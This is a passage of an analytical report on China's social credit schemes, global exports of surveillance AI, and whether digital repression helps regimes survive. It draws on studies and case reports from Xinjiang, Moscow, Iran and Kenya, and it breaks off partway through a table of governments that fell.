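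An analysis published by the investment news site Fondsnieuws says that social credit does not involve AI, though this is not quite true of every scheme with that name. *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a summary by Stanford's SCCEI of research on the city pilots, refers to "limited use of advanced algorithms". Technology companies use algorithms in their commercial credit scores, and Shapotou plans to help develop automated risk warnings and credit indices. But there is no good reason to treat the court blacklist or Meritown's points as evidence of how AI can help a dictatorship.

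### Petitioners, protesters and journalists

Social credit has political uses despite its simple technology. According to the same Stanford summary, at least 10 local governments have written penalties for petitioners and protesters into their schemes. If all 10 were among the 43 pilot cities of 2018, they would make up almost a quarter of the pilots, but only about 3% of all Chinese cities. The real number may be higher, since some local rules may be hard to find. However, officials may not regularly impose these penalties, and a count of rules does not show how many people have lost points or benefits for petitioning.

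The court blacklist can affect critics even if none of its rules are political. Liu Hu, an investigative journalist, lost a defamation case and then could not book a flight, because a court had blacklisted him for failing to comply with its judgment. Formally, the court treated him like any other defendant who ignores a ruling. Officials who can win defamation cases against journalists can therefore use an ordinary debt-collection tool against them.

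Cases like Liu's are probably a very small share of the more than two million listings each year, most of which concern money. But the national totals do not separate critics from debtors, so nobody can calculate the share from them.

Some travel restrictions on activists come from systems other than social credit. For example, the police blacklist that keeps petitioners off trains to Beijing belongs to the Golden Shield Project, and it would work just as well if China abolished every credit scheme.

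### What happens to support when people learn about repression

Opinion surveys in China have found almost 80% support for social credit. *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka, 2019) found the strongest approval among wealthier, better-educated and urban people. Some of this support may come from people who expect to benefit, since urban residents in Meritown have far more opportunities to earn rewards than rural residents do.

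Another explanation is that people do not know about the political uses. Xu, Kostka and Cao tested this in 2019 with 750 students at elite universities in three regions, and reported the results in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022). They randomly assigned the students to four groups. One group read about how social credit keeps order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read about repression, such as the punishment of a citizen who had criticised the government. A third read about both, and the fourth about neither.

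Learning about repression reduced students' support for social credit by 12%, or about 0.9 points from an average of 7.5 out of 10. Reading about public order made no difference, probably because students had heard that message many times. The researchers also examined 646 state media reports. Only 2.8% were negative, and just one sentence in one of those mentioned possible political repression.

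Support fell more among students who had learned about social credit only from state media, which fits the idea that the information surprised them. Because students were randomly assigned, the information itself probably caused the fall. However, they gave their opinions soon after reading, so the experiment did not measure how long the change lasted. Their support, at roughly 6.6 out of 10, was still above the midpoint of the scale. Chen and Zhan later found a proportionally similar fall for phone surveillance.

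Information had a much larger effect in another survey. In *What do young Chinese think about social credit?*, Rieger, Wang and Ohlberg (2020) asked young people in China and Germany about a proposal to combine many kinds of behaviour into one score. Among the Chinese respondents, approval fell from 53% to 29% after they read about possible positive and negative effects. German approval rose slightly, so asking the question twice does not by itself explain the fall. The single score that many people imagine China already has would apparently be much less popular there than the schemes that exist.

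These results suggest that censorship helps protect the reputation of social credit, but they do not show that people would resist it if they knew more. In a separate online survey of 2,028 people, 62% said they would see a friend with a low score differently or hesitate to think well of them. If people avoid low scorers, a point scheme can punish someone through their friends even if officials only publish the score.

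### Whether a fragmented system still helps the state repress

Some scholars accept that there is no single score but still regard social credit as a foundation for tighter control. In *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System*, a commentary on the 2025 guidance, Backer (2025) argues that rivalry between agencies over data and punishments blocked the early ambition to build one comprehensive system. He thinks the ambition survives in separate projects for courts, finance and cities, which the Party could later connect. The guidance supports part of this argument, since it makes data sharing between agencies the default, with refusal as an exception.

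Daum, a prominent critic of the myth of the single score, does not conclude that the system is harmless. In *Untrustworthy*, he points out that China lacks independent courts, free media and a healthy civil society, so little would stop the government from experimenting with more intrusive technology. This also weakens the limits on social credit itself, because a petitioner who loses points in breach of the 2025 guidance has to complain to officials who answer to the Party.

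How much social credit adds to the state's repressive capacity depends on what the state could already do. The court blacklist connects identity numbers to banks and ticket sellers, so officials could extend a travel ban to a new group without building anything new. But police could already stop petitioners at stations, and a determined debtor like Gu could still fly abroad. Company ratings and loan records are much less useful for finding opponents than messages, locations and faces. Police collect those through other systems, most intensively in Xinjiang. Brussee argues that the myth of the score distracts people from this invasive surveillance.

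Social credit may strengthen the state's control over its own employees more than over petitioners. Since 2020, public servants in Meritown have had to earn points through volunteering every year to remain eligible for promotion. Officials who ignore the scheme can lose their careers, which is a heavier penalty than losing a heating discount, as petitioners with low scores can. If this makes local staff more obedient, it could also make them more willing to carry out orders against petitioners, but nobody has yet tested this.

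## Surveillance exports, repression and regime survival across countries

Researchers cannot determine from China alone whether surveillance AI helps regimes survive, because China's regime has not fallen. They need to compare many countries, including some whose governments lost power. Many of these countries buy their systems from Chinese companies, which owe part of their strength to police contracts that follow unrest in China.

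### From police contracts to exports

Beraja and colleagues call a Chinese police contract "politically motivated" if the prefecture that signed it had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. They tracked how much new software each facial recognition firm produced before and after its first such contract. Within two years of that contract, firms had released about 10 more products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five were for commercial customers and three or four for governments. Before the contract, the firms' output had followed the same path as other firms' output.

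A police contract gives a firm money and access to government data, such as video from street cameras, which it can use to train software for other customers. To separate the effect of police work from that of government work in general, the researchers compared police contractors with firms whose first contract came from a different agency in a place with similar unrest. The police contractors produced 9.8 more products. When the researchers controlled for firm size and contract value, the gap shrank to 4.0 and was no longer statistically significant. They argue that this overcorrects, because the money is one of the ways a contract helps. Even so, the evidence that firms grow after a police contract is stronger than the evidence that police work helps them more than other government work.

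Firms with politically motivated police contracts were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to begin exporting than firms with other government contracts, which Beraja and colleagues describe as a tripling. Exporting remained rare, however, since only 1% of the firms that won such contracts sold anything abroad between 2014 and 2021. The estimated increase can exceed 1 point because the estimates give more weight to firms with many subsidiaries, so a few large groups probably account for most of the result.

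### Who buys surveillance AI

Beraja and colleagues built their later trade dataset to see where the exports go. They started with the 1,300 sources behind Feldstein's index of AI surveillance and confirmed that 313 described real deals. They then searched company websites and news reports for every surveillance AI firm they could identify, which brought the total to 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. Some buyers are private companies, which often work as subcontractors for governments.

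The main analysis covers the 100 largest economies, in which China made 238 deals with 83 countries and the United States 211 deals with 57. The average country signed the following number of deals:

| Seller | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies import more surveillance AI in total. Autocracies and weak democracies import more only relative to their purchases of other advanced products, such as robots and genetic technology, which Beraja and colleagues use as a benchmark. After controlling for the size of each economy and the distance between buyer and seller, they find that an autocracy or weak democracy is 3.8 percentage points less likely than a mature democracy to buy one of these products from a given country. For surveillance AI, the gap is only about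 half a percentage point.

China's own sales favour undemocratic buyers much more clearly. Relative to the same benchmark, China is 22 points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while American sales show no such bias. Neither Chinese foreign aid nor American companies' bans on sales explain the difference. Only three of the 23 American firms have announced a ban, and the pattern existed before the first one in 2018. The benchmark is less helpful for China than for other sellers because China appears to sell other advanced products to almost every country, so those sales can show little political bias.

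Governments also buy surveillance technology for reasons other than politics. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that a country's income predicts whether it adopts Huawei's city surveillance package about as well as its freedom rating does. Greitens (2020) found that countries with high crime rates, and countries strategically important to China, are more likely to adopt Chinese surveillance technology. Income and crime probably also affect how long governments last, so simply comparing buyers with non-buyers would mix their effects with those of the technology.

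### Purchases in years of unrest

Unrest seems to prompt governments outside China to buy surveillance AI, as it does in Chinese prefectures. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rises by 1 standard deviation (SD), the chance that the country signs a surveillance AI deal with China in the same year rises by 7.3 percentage points. With controls for each country's trend over time, the estimate is 9.4 points, but the 95% interval runs from almost zero to nearly 19.

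Beraja and colleagues found no such response in mature democracies, in purchases of other advanced products or in purchases of American surveillance AI. Imports of Chinese weapons follow a pattern similar to that of Chinese surveillance AI, but Chinese investment in construction does not. Governments in trouble therefore seem to look specifically for means of coercion, including AI.

The order of purchases and unrest is harder to establish across countries than it was in China, because the trade data are annual while the Chinese data are quarterly. In annual data, a deal in January followed by riots in November looks the same as riots in January followed by a deal in November. The researchers found no rise in purchases in the years before unrest, which makes it less likely that governments were buying ahead of it, but doesn't show which came first within a given year.

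Their measure of unrest is also very broad. It comes from GDELT, a database of events in news reports, and includes 12 of its 20 main event types, among them investigations, sanctions and expressions of disapproval. One of their example headlines is about police in Laos arresting eight activists who were planning a protest. Some of what they count as unrest is therefore repression, and it would not be surprising if governments bought cameras in the same year that they arrested more people.

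### Why worse elections do not prove that the imports caused them

In the trade study by Beraja and colleagues, elections deteriorated more in countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during years of high unrest. The study used an index of whether the opposition can run without harassment, whether the media are biased, whether voting is peaceful and whether monitors are present. It compared the index in 2005–2007 with its level about 13 years later in 46 autocracies and weak democracies. In countries that imported one standard deviation more of the technology in high-unrest years, the index fell by 0.56 points more than in others. This is a large difference, since the index typically varies by about 0.6 points between such countries.

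Beraja and colleagues suggest that the imports and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten its control. They do not claim that the imports caused the decline. Suppose a president who fears losing the next election bans the main opposition party, jails several editors and orders 2,000 cameras within a few months. The next election will be much less fair than the last, but it would have been just as unfair without the cameras.

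The comparison also doesn't account for the order of events. A country whose elections deteriorated in 2009 but that bought its first system in 2018 fits the pattern as well as one that bought first. When the researchers looked only at the two years after each purchase, they again found a decline. That puts the events in the right order, but the president in the example would still produce the same result.

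When autocracies and weak democracies import American surveillance AI in years of high unrest, their elections deteriorate by 0.67 points, similar to the estimate for Chinese imports, although the American estimate is less precise. American systems might do as much damage as Chinese ones, but a simpler explanation is that governments that buy surveillance AI during unrest are usually already undermining elections.

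The study also comes close to measuring regime survival. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest, one became a consolidated democracy. Of the 23 that imported less, five did. The gap between these rates, 4.7% and 21.7%, is based on only six countries that became consolidated democracies. If imports made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 19% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples.

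Reverse causation could also produce the gap, because a country that became democratic early in the period had less time as an autocracy to order cameras in response to unrest. The figures also cover only changes to democracy, so they leave out cases where one autocracy replaced another.

### The same technology under different governments

Imports of Chinese surveillance AI are not linked to worse elections everywhere. Beraja and colleagues found no clear decline in the election index among mature democracies that imported it in years of high unrest. This suggests that institutions influence how governments use the technology. An independent court, for example, can stop the police from tracking demonstrators, whoever made the cameras. *Digital Authoritarianism*, a preprint that compares digital repression across regime types, found that democracies generally hold back from using the capacity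 they have, but that those with illiberal leaders repress digitally in much the same way as autocracies. A democracy that imports surveillance AI could therefore begin using it for repression after electing an illiberal leader.

Chinese technology does not necessarily make a country more authoritarian. Gagliardone (2020) studied Chinese support for communications in Africa and concluded that greater Chinese financing had not led to more authoritarianism or to the adoption of a Chinese model of the internet. Gagliardone was more worried about the "Safe City" packages that the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE sell to large African cities, because these can expose people to intrusive surveillance where rules on their use are weak.

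### What African governments have spent

Those packages have since become a large business. Eleven African governments had spent at least $2 billion on AI-enabled surveillance of public spaces, according to a report by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, described in IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). The systems connect thousands of cameras to a command centre and add facial recognition or number-plate readers. CIPESA's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*, an interview with one of the report's editors, says the largest known investments are in Nigeria (over $470 million), Mauritius ($456 million) and Kenya ($219 million), and the true total is probably much higher. Chinese packages typically come with soft loans, according to Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech*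 (2026), so even a government short of cash can buy one.

The Institute of Development Studies' *Nigeria spending billions of dollars on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) gave an earlier and much larger figure for Nigeria that covers all kinds of surveillance technology. It put the country's known contracts between 2013 and 2022 at $2.7 billion or more, or $12 per citizen. Nigeria has spent about $2 per citizen on AI-enabled surveillance of public spaces alone, compared with around $350 per citizen in Mauritius, which has about 1.3 million people.

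Mauritius is a democracy, so surveillance spending is a poor guide to how authoritarian a government is. The location of the cameras is a better one. African Arguments reports that they tend to appear along protest routes, around opposition activity and in politically sensitive neighbourhoods, but also in business districts, where they could be meant to deter theft. The spending has not guaranteed political survival either. Voters in three of the 11 countries, Zambia, Senegal and Mauritius, have removed the governing party or coalition since 2021.

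Some researchers think such packages matter more in these countries than in China. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) points out that recorded protest in China has continued to rise despite the cameras, and that China built its surveillance over decades on a dense network of neighbourhood committees and local police. A government without such a network could never have copied China's system, but it can now buy some of the same capabilities ready-made. On this view, AI greatly strengthens elected governments that are becoming dictatorships but adds little to established dictatorships.

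The argument is plausible for identifying people, since a camera can recognise a face without an informer's help. It is weaker for what comes after identification, because someone still has to find and detain the person. *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression* (2025) examined which combinations of conditions accompany high levels of covert repression. It found that digital technology mattered in combination with a history of overt repression, and that two other routes to covert repression involved no digital technology. This suggests that new tools help most where the police already know how to repress, the opposite of what Carrozza and colleagues expect.

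### Digital repression, protest and collapse

The trade and spending figures measure purchases, so testing whether repression helps regimes survive requires a measure of repression that covers many countries over many years. The best known is an index by Frantz and colleagues that combines six expert ratings. In their data, higher scores are associated with less protest, but the link between scores and survival almost disappears when they compare each regime with itself over time.

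Frantz and colleagues estimate the effect of digital repression on protest from changes within regimes. They control for each country's digital capacity, its population, how long the leader has been in office, the time since the last protest and how much people use domestic online media. Between 2001 and 2017, the effect on whether any protest occurred in a given year became weaker, while the effect on the number of protests became stronger. They regard the yearly indicator as a measure of whether protests start, and the count as a better measure of whether they grow. Digital repression may therefore have become less useful for preventing protests from starting and more useful for keeping them from growing.

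The survival analysis estimates the chance that a regime collapses in a given year, excluding regimes that a foreign army overthrew. The controls include income per head, the regime's age and whether a party or the military leads it. In the comparison between regimes, the average reduction in risk is 1.3 percentage points, about a third of the usual risk. The reduction grows from about 1 point early in the period to about 2 points at the end.

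This comparison is between regimes with some of the highest scores, like North Korea and Saudi Arabia, and regimes with some of the lowest, like Madagascar's. North Korea also has a huge security apparatus and Saudi Arabia has oil, and statistical controls are unlikely to remove all such differences. The comparison of each regime with itself largely avoids this problem, and it found almost no effect.

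However, a null result based on only 41 collapses in roughly 1,080 regime-years is not very informative. Suppose digital repression was high in half of those years and low in the other half, and that high repression reduced the annual risk of collapse by 1.3 percentage points. We would then expect about 17 collapses in the high-repression half and 24 in the low-repression half, a gap of 7. Chance alone would often produce a gap of 6 even if repression had no effect, so the data can't rule out either a useful benefit to dictators or no benefit at all.

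Frantz and colleagues also note that the typical dictatorship lasted about a decade between 1946 and 2000, and has lasted almost 25 years since then. This is weak evidence that technology helps dictatorships survive, because regimes still in place in 2000 had already outlived the fragile ones, and few governments had facial recognition for much of the period after 2000.

### What expert ratings can support

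The index is a reasonable measure of how severely a government restricts people online but a poor measure of how sophisticated its tools are, because it gives a lot of weight to crude methods such as shutting down the internet. China's average score for 2000 to 2017 ranks only eighth, below those of South Sudan, Myanmar and Turkmenistan, none of which had anything like China's technology. Tunisia's old regime, which protesters overthrew in 2011, ranks third.

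Hindsight is a more serious problem for the survival estimates. The project behind the ratings first published data in 2019 but covers the years since 2000, so experts must have rated most years long afterwards. An expert who knows that a regime survived a wave of protest may remember its censors as more effective than they seemed at the time. Frantz and colleagues use the previous year's score, but this does not help because hindsight can affect that score too.

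The six ratings also agree very closely, with a reliability score of 0.94 out of 1. This could mean that governments that filter the internet also monitor social media, or that experts form one general impression and apply it to every question. The score doesn't show which is true. A check against records that experts did not create, such as measurements of internet traffic during shutdowns, would be more convincing.

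The same caution applies to the study's finding that torture and political killings tend to rise when a regime's digital repression rises from one year to the next. Frantz and colleagues conclude that dictators use technology to choose targets for violence rather than to replace it. In Egypt, for example, the authorities put software on dissidents' phones to read their messages and track their movements, and reports linked the operation to the arrest of at least 33 opposition figures. Experts from the same larger project rated both digital repression and violence, so if a country's reputation worsened in a given year, both scores could rise. But the result also held with a separate measure of violence, and it fits the rise in arrests that Xu found in China.

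### Measuring protests that never happen

Successful surveillance may leave little for experts or journalists to notice. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two episodes in Zimbabwe. In March 2011, the authorities learned that the opposition was planning a march, arrested organisers and deployed riot police, and no march took place. The United States expressed concern. In August 2018, soldiers fired on crowds after a disputed election, and the United States imposed sanctions.

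Andirin and colleagues start from a model of a government that watches for signs of protest to measure the first kind of repression. Blocking a protest is disruptive because it means closing streets or cutting off communications, so the government does it only when a protest seems likely enough. If it acts whenever the chance exceeds 20%, the only protests that occur are the few that seemed less likely than that. Protests are therefore harder to predict when a government does more to prevent them.

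The index applies this idea to security alerts from 2010 to 2019 issued by Crisis24, a company that warns travellers and businesses of trouble. A country scores 0 for any month in which the alerts announce at least one protest in advance, and 1 for any other month. Andirin and colleagues checked the quality of the alerts against severe natural disasters, which nobody can hide. The alerts captured more than 89% of them, compared with 38% for the most similar public database.

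A contented country with no protests also scores 1, which is an obvious weakness of the index. The researchers respond that during states of emergency, the index often correctly indicates prevention even in months with protests. It also stays high where repression is known to have outlasted the formal emergency. These checks make the index credible for following one country through a crisis, but less credible for ranking countries such as Denmark and Vietnam against each other.

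Using the index, Andirin and colleagues found that when rising commodity export prices make a government richer, preventive repression increases but violent suppression of protest does not. World prices mostly do not depend on domestic politics, so this is better evidence of causation than most cross-country comparisons. The finding also raises a problem for the trade study, because if an oil boom pays for both cameras and more informers, an analyst could credit the cameras with what the informers achieved.

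Suppressing protests predicted new international sanctions, but preventing them did not. A government that can stop protests early therefore avoids sanctions that a more violent one would face, which makes any technology that helps with prevention more attractive. The index does not record which technology a government used, but researchers could combine it with dated surveillance contracts to see whether protests become harder to predict after a country installs facial recognition.

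### Studies that measure survival directly

Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, studied the political survival of leaders in 81 authoritarian countries between 2000 and 2014. They found that leaders were more likely to stay in power where the regime used online disinformation more actively. They argue that disinformation helps a ruler justify purges and deter rivals within the elite. Their focus on elites is valuable because most research on digital repression concerns protest, although insiders have removed many more autocrats than protesters have.

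The finding is about the survival of leaders, though, and a regime can outlast several of them. It is also about propaganda, which governments in those years produced largely without AI. Disinformation may also be a result of a leader's survival rather than a cause of it, since a ruler who has already defeated his rivals could find it easier to organise a disinformation campaign.

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of AI on regime survival. The trade study has data on AI but compares only six transitions to democracy, while Frantz and colleagues have data on survival but no rating that covers facial recognition. Better data alone will not close this gap quickly, because few dictatorships collapse. Frantz and colleagues' sample had about 63 dictatorships a year, and at a failure rate of 3.7%, only two or three of them collapse each year. Ten more years would add about 23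 collapses, little more than half the number already studied, which was too small to settle whether digital repression as a whole affects regime survival.

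## What happened in countries that used these systems against opponents

So few dictatorships collapse that statistics cannot yet show whether surveillance AI keeps them in power. Individual cases can still reveal whom the software flagged and who acted on that information. But a writer can easily choose cases to fit a conclusion, such as Xinjiang to argue that cameras crush dissent or Bangladesh to argue that they are useless.

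### Choosing cases by what a government had

Studies are more reliable when researchers choose cases by what a government had installed, before looking at what happened. If ten governments buy the same system and six survive their next wave of mass protest, someone who studies only those six will find that the system worked every time. Even the true survival rate of 60% doesn't show that the system helped unless it is compared with the rate for governments without it, which might also be 60%.

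In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compare six systems, from American number-plate readers to a police platform in Xinjiang. They required credible evidence that each system used machine learning or similar statistical methods, as well as good documentation in English. The second requirement favours notorious systems, because reporters rarely investigate software that sits unused. They also looked for features that enable repression and left those that restrain it for later work. Their study can therefore show how such systems serve repression, but not how often they do.

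China, Russia and Iran all had working surveillance systems before their recent crackdowns. The hardest question in each case is what the police would have achieved without AI. Earlier crackdowns in the same country give a rough idea.

### Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang use a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to watch the region's Uyghurs. It combines biometric and medical records, electricity use, phone locations and messages, and data on second-hand cars, according to Sania and colleagues. Some of the cameras connected to it run algorithms meant to pick out Uyghur faces. Officials add their own observations, for example that a resident has donated to a mosque.

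The platform flags people for the police to investigate, using methods much cruder than its data collection. Sania and colleagues found that detentions were based on simple rules rather than machine-learning predictions. When Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's phone app in 2019, it found that officers were told to investigate people who used too much electricity or often avoided their front door, and applying such rules requires a lot of data but no AI.

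Surveillance in Xinjiang also required many people. The region advertised about 90,000 security jobs in the year to July 2017 and built thousands of small police stations. More than a million officials visited or stayed in the homes of Uyghurs and other minorities, where they could question children and look for prayer mats. A leaked government bulletin describes one week in June 2017, when the region's surveillance platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention. They thus detained about two thirds of the people flagged, which suggests that officials did little to filter out harmless ones.

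China has persecuted people on this scale without computers. In the Anti-Rightist Campaign of the late 1950s, officials used denunciations and quotas to label more than half a million people as enemies, and sent many to labour camps. The government could probably have filled the camps in Xinjiang from informers' lists too, but the platform probably made selection faster and identified people no informer had reported, such as those who had installed a certain file-sharing app.

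Organised protest by Uyghurs has been almost invisible since 2017. But the camps held perhaps a million people, and detaining that many would silence most communities however the police chose whom to detain. Xinjiang is strong evidence that a state with enough staff can turn automated flags into mass detention, but it provides little evidence of how much the automation added.

### China's protests of November 2022

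China's most widespread political protests in decades also began in Xinjiang. On 24 November 2022, a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, the regional capital, killed ten people. Many Chinese blamed Covid restrictions for trapping the victims. Urumqi residents, mostly from China's Han majority, marched the next day. Within three days, crowds had gathered in Shanghai, Beijing, Chengdu, Wuhan and other cities, and on dozens of university campuses. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper to mock the censors.

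These cities had some of the densest camera networks in the world, and health apps recorded where residents went. The systems still failed to prevent the protests, probably because there was little to detect in advance. Preventive repression works by finding organisers before a crowd forms. The fire gave millions of people the same reason to protest on the same weekend, and many went to places where others had already gathered.

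The police were much better at finding protesters afterwards. The New York Times described a man in Beijing who had worn a balaclava and goggles and changed his jacket on the way home. Police called him the next day because his phone had been near the protest. Officers also stopped people in the street to search their phones for foreign apps. They detained some participants for months, including a young book editor who had attended a vigil in Beijing.

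On 7 December the government abandoned most of its Covid controls. It had already eased some rules on 11 November, and the virus was spreading faster than lockdowns could contain it, so the change was probably coming anyway, though the protests may have hastened it, perhaps by months.

Without phone data and facial recognition, police would have found fewer of the participants, but they would still have found some. After the Tiananmen protests of 1989, they hunted student leaders using television footage, wanted posters and informers. No protests like those against the lockdowns followed in the next few years. Tracing may have frightened people, but the lockdowns had also ended.

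### Moscow's metro

Russia has used facial recognition against individual opponents more openly. In August 2019 Nikolai Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him on the messaging app Telegram, identified him and detained him in the metro a week later, and a Russian court fined him. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that the police had used facial recognition and ruled that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression.

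The metro's system, Sfera, can draw on passport records and other government databases. Sania and colleagues report that the authorities presented it as a modern way to pay fares, and that developers trained it partly on data from an app for exposing people's identities. A 2022 law that restricts the use of biometric data exempts the police and security services.

By 2022, police had used Sfera, Moscow's facial recognition system, to detain 141 people over protests. Many Muscovites who had protested before also said that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, when no protest had begun. This is some of the clearest evidence that a government has used facial recognition to prevent protest. But the police already knew these people's names from earlier arrests. They used the software to find out where each person was that morning, and an officer had to be nearby to make the arrest.

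The 141 known cases are few compared with detentions through ordinary policing. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests, counted nearly 20,000 detentions in 2022 over opposition to the war in Ukraine. The 141 would be less than 1% of that total, although the two counts do not cover exactly the same events. The true number of cases is probably higher, because people rarely learn how the police found them. Their effect may also be larger than the count suggests, since stopping one experienced organiser may matter more than arresting 50 people in a crowd.

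Russia has since extended the method to men avoiding military service. In April 2023, Moscow's chief recruitment officer said that the city would use its cameras to find them. The police had to do little more than add names to a watch list. They could not use the cameras to find the hundreds of thousands of Russians who had left the country after the government announced a mobilisation in September 2022.

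Anti-war protest would probably have faded without Sfera. Russian police had ended the protests over the jailing of opposition leader Alexei Navalny in early 2021 mainly through mass arrests, and a law of March 2022 threatened people with up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about the army. The most serious threat to Vladimir Putin's rule came in June 2023, when the Wagner mercenary group seized a military headquarters in southern Russia and sent an armed column towards Moscow. Facial recognition was no help to the government then, because the group's leader was already well known.

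### What Iran had before the protests

*Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of Surveillance and Interception on Citizens* (2025), a study by the digital rights group Holistic Resilience, found no working national facial recognition system in Iran. It describes official claims about AI as exaggerated and the real network as a patchwork of local projects. When the authorities pursued women for not wearing the hijab in several cities in 2025, they identified the women through number plates, phones and civil records instead of faces.

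Reporting unveiled women through the Nazer app doesn't require AI, and neither does identifying protesters from their phones. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025), a vetted member of the public who sees an unveiled woman in a car enters its number plate, the place and the time into the app. The system alerts the police and texts the car's registered owner a threat to impound it. Protesters are identified using a device that imitates a mobile phone tower to collect the numbers of nearby phones, and a national register that links each SIM card to an identity number.

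Leaked contracts show that Iran bought FindFace, a powerful facial recognition program. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) reports that a Russian company licensed it to an Iranian start-up in 2019. A 2020 contract, worth about €80,000, was for searching recorded images against up to 100 million faces. A 2021 contract, worth about €180,000, covered live recognition on 200 cameras. An internal document indicates that the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime, and the Ministry of Intelligence both used the software.

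The two accounts can both be true. Two hundred live cameras are too few to monitor a country of 90 million people, so Iran could own FindFace and still lack a national system. Searching recorded images doesn't require a network, because agents can collect the footage by hand. Iran International's *Security forces pressure shop owners to hand over CCTV footage* (2026) describes agents visiting shops and homes in January 2026 to demand recordings from security cameras. The police would have had little reason to go door to door if they had been able to view most private cameras remotely.

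### Iran's protests of 2025–2026

Protests over the collapse of Iran's economy began on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces. Some early participants received a text message saying the authorities had noted their "presence at illegal gatherings". Researchers concluded that the government had probably tracked their phones, according to The Irish Times' *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (2026). The warnings may have kept some people at home, but the crowds continued to grow.

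On the evening of 8 January, Iran's government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. Network measurements cited in the UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* show that almost all internet connections were abruptly lost that day. Millions of people were in the streets, and security forces fired on crowds with rifles and heavy machine guns, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). The government put the death toll at 3,117, while a human rights organisation counted more than 7,000. Abdelilah and Métézeau cite early estimates of more than 30,000.

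Gunfire and the shutdown ended the protests, and neither depends on AI. The shutdown may have hampered surveillance for a time, since people who cannot use their phones produce less data for the police to collect. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian cybersecurity researcher, assumes the authorities used FindFace during the protests, but nobody has been able to verify this.

Surveillance mattered more in the following weeks. A human rights organisation estimated that the authorities had arrested more than 50,000 people by mid-February. Interrogators confronted detainees with facial recognition results and phone data. A security official told reporters that the aim was to find the "leaders of the riots". An activist quoted in The Standard's *Iranian security use dragnet spanning the entire country to arrest protesters* said that the authorities used footage from streets, shops and drones to follow protesters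 to their homes and workplaces. Her group had verified the names of more than 2,200 detainees, including 106 doctors. Gulf News' *Drones, automation and speed* reported that police also used drones to identify people who had only chanted slogans from their homes.

Some of the punishment required no arrest. The authorities suspended the SIM cards of people who had posted about the protests, and others had trouble using their bank accounts. After an earlier crackdown in June 2025, journalists and activists had to delete posts or publish support for the government to get their SIM cards back. Such penalties take the state little effort, because a clerk can cut someone off from banking and other essential services without a trial.

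No published figures show how many of the 50,000 were found through software. Police caught many people at the scene, and others gave themselves away. Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) describes a student who had been jailed for filming protests in his home town. Intelligence officers pressured a young woman in Istanbul over her Instagram posts by threatening to arrest her mother in Iran. Without AI, Iran would still have had its informers, paramilitary volunteers and SIM register, but it would probably have arrested fewer people who had stood in a crowd, left no trace online and gone home.

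By October, many Iranians had told Reuters that fear was keeping people off the streets. They had reasons to be afraid besides surveillance. The authorities had executed at least 29 men over the protests by September, five of them in public, according to *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (UN News, 2026). The United States and Israel had been attacking Iran since 28 February, which allowed the government to treat protest as collaboration with an enemy.

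Iran's recent history also suggests that the fear may not last. After Mahsa Amini's death in the custody of the morality police set off protests in 2022–23, the authorities traced participants and eventually executed 12 men. Three years later, even larger crowds came out. Tracing may have delayed these protests, but it did not prevent them once the economy collapsed.

The cameras may also have endangered the leadership. An airstrike killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day of the war. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* cites two anonymous sources who said that hacked Iranian surveillance cameras were used to help plan the strike. The regime survived his death, as authoritarian regimes often do when they lose a leader.

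### Protests in more open countries

Governments that face real elections also trace protesters. Kenya is one of Africa's largest known spenders on AI-enabled surveillance, but crowds still stormed its parliament over a tax bill in June 2024. As in China, the government gave way on policy and then pursued its critics. President William Ruto withdrew the bill, and Kenya's national human rights commission then recorded 82 abductions of government critics and protesters in about six months. Local journalists reported that police had located people through phone records, but the main phone company denied sharing customers' data without a court order.

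Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) examines facial recognition in Brazil, the United Kingdom, and Israel and the Palestinian territories, with a separate section on its use at protests. In Britain, 13 police forces use vans that scan the faces of passers-by, and Sania and colleagues found that officers have wide discretion over when to deploy them. Of the six systems they studied, officials are confirmed to have shut down only one, a welfare fraud detector in Amsterdam that failed a series of audits for bias. Independent auditors can bring about a shutdown only where the government gives them access.

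### Governments that fell anyway

Four governments that fell to protest or revolt in 2024 and 2025 had at least some means of digital surveillance or control:

| Government | Digital tools | What the security forces did |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, August 2024 | A national centre for intercepting calls and internet traffic, and tools for copying data from phones | Police shot protesters for weeks, then the army declined to fire on crowds |
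| Syria, December 2024 | Internet monitoring equipment, alongside a vast network of informers | The army abandoned one city after another to rebels |
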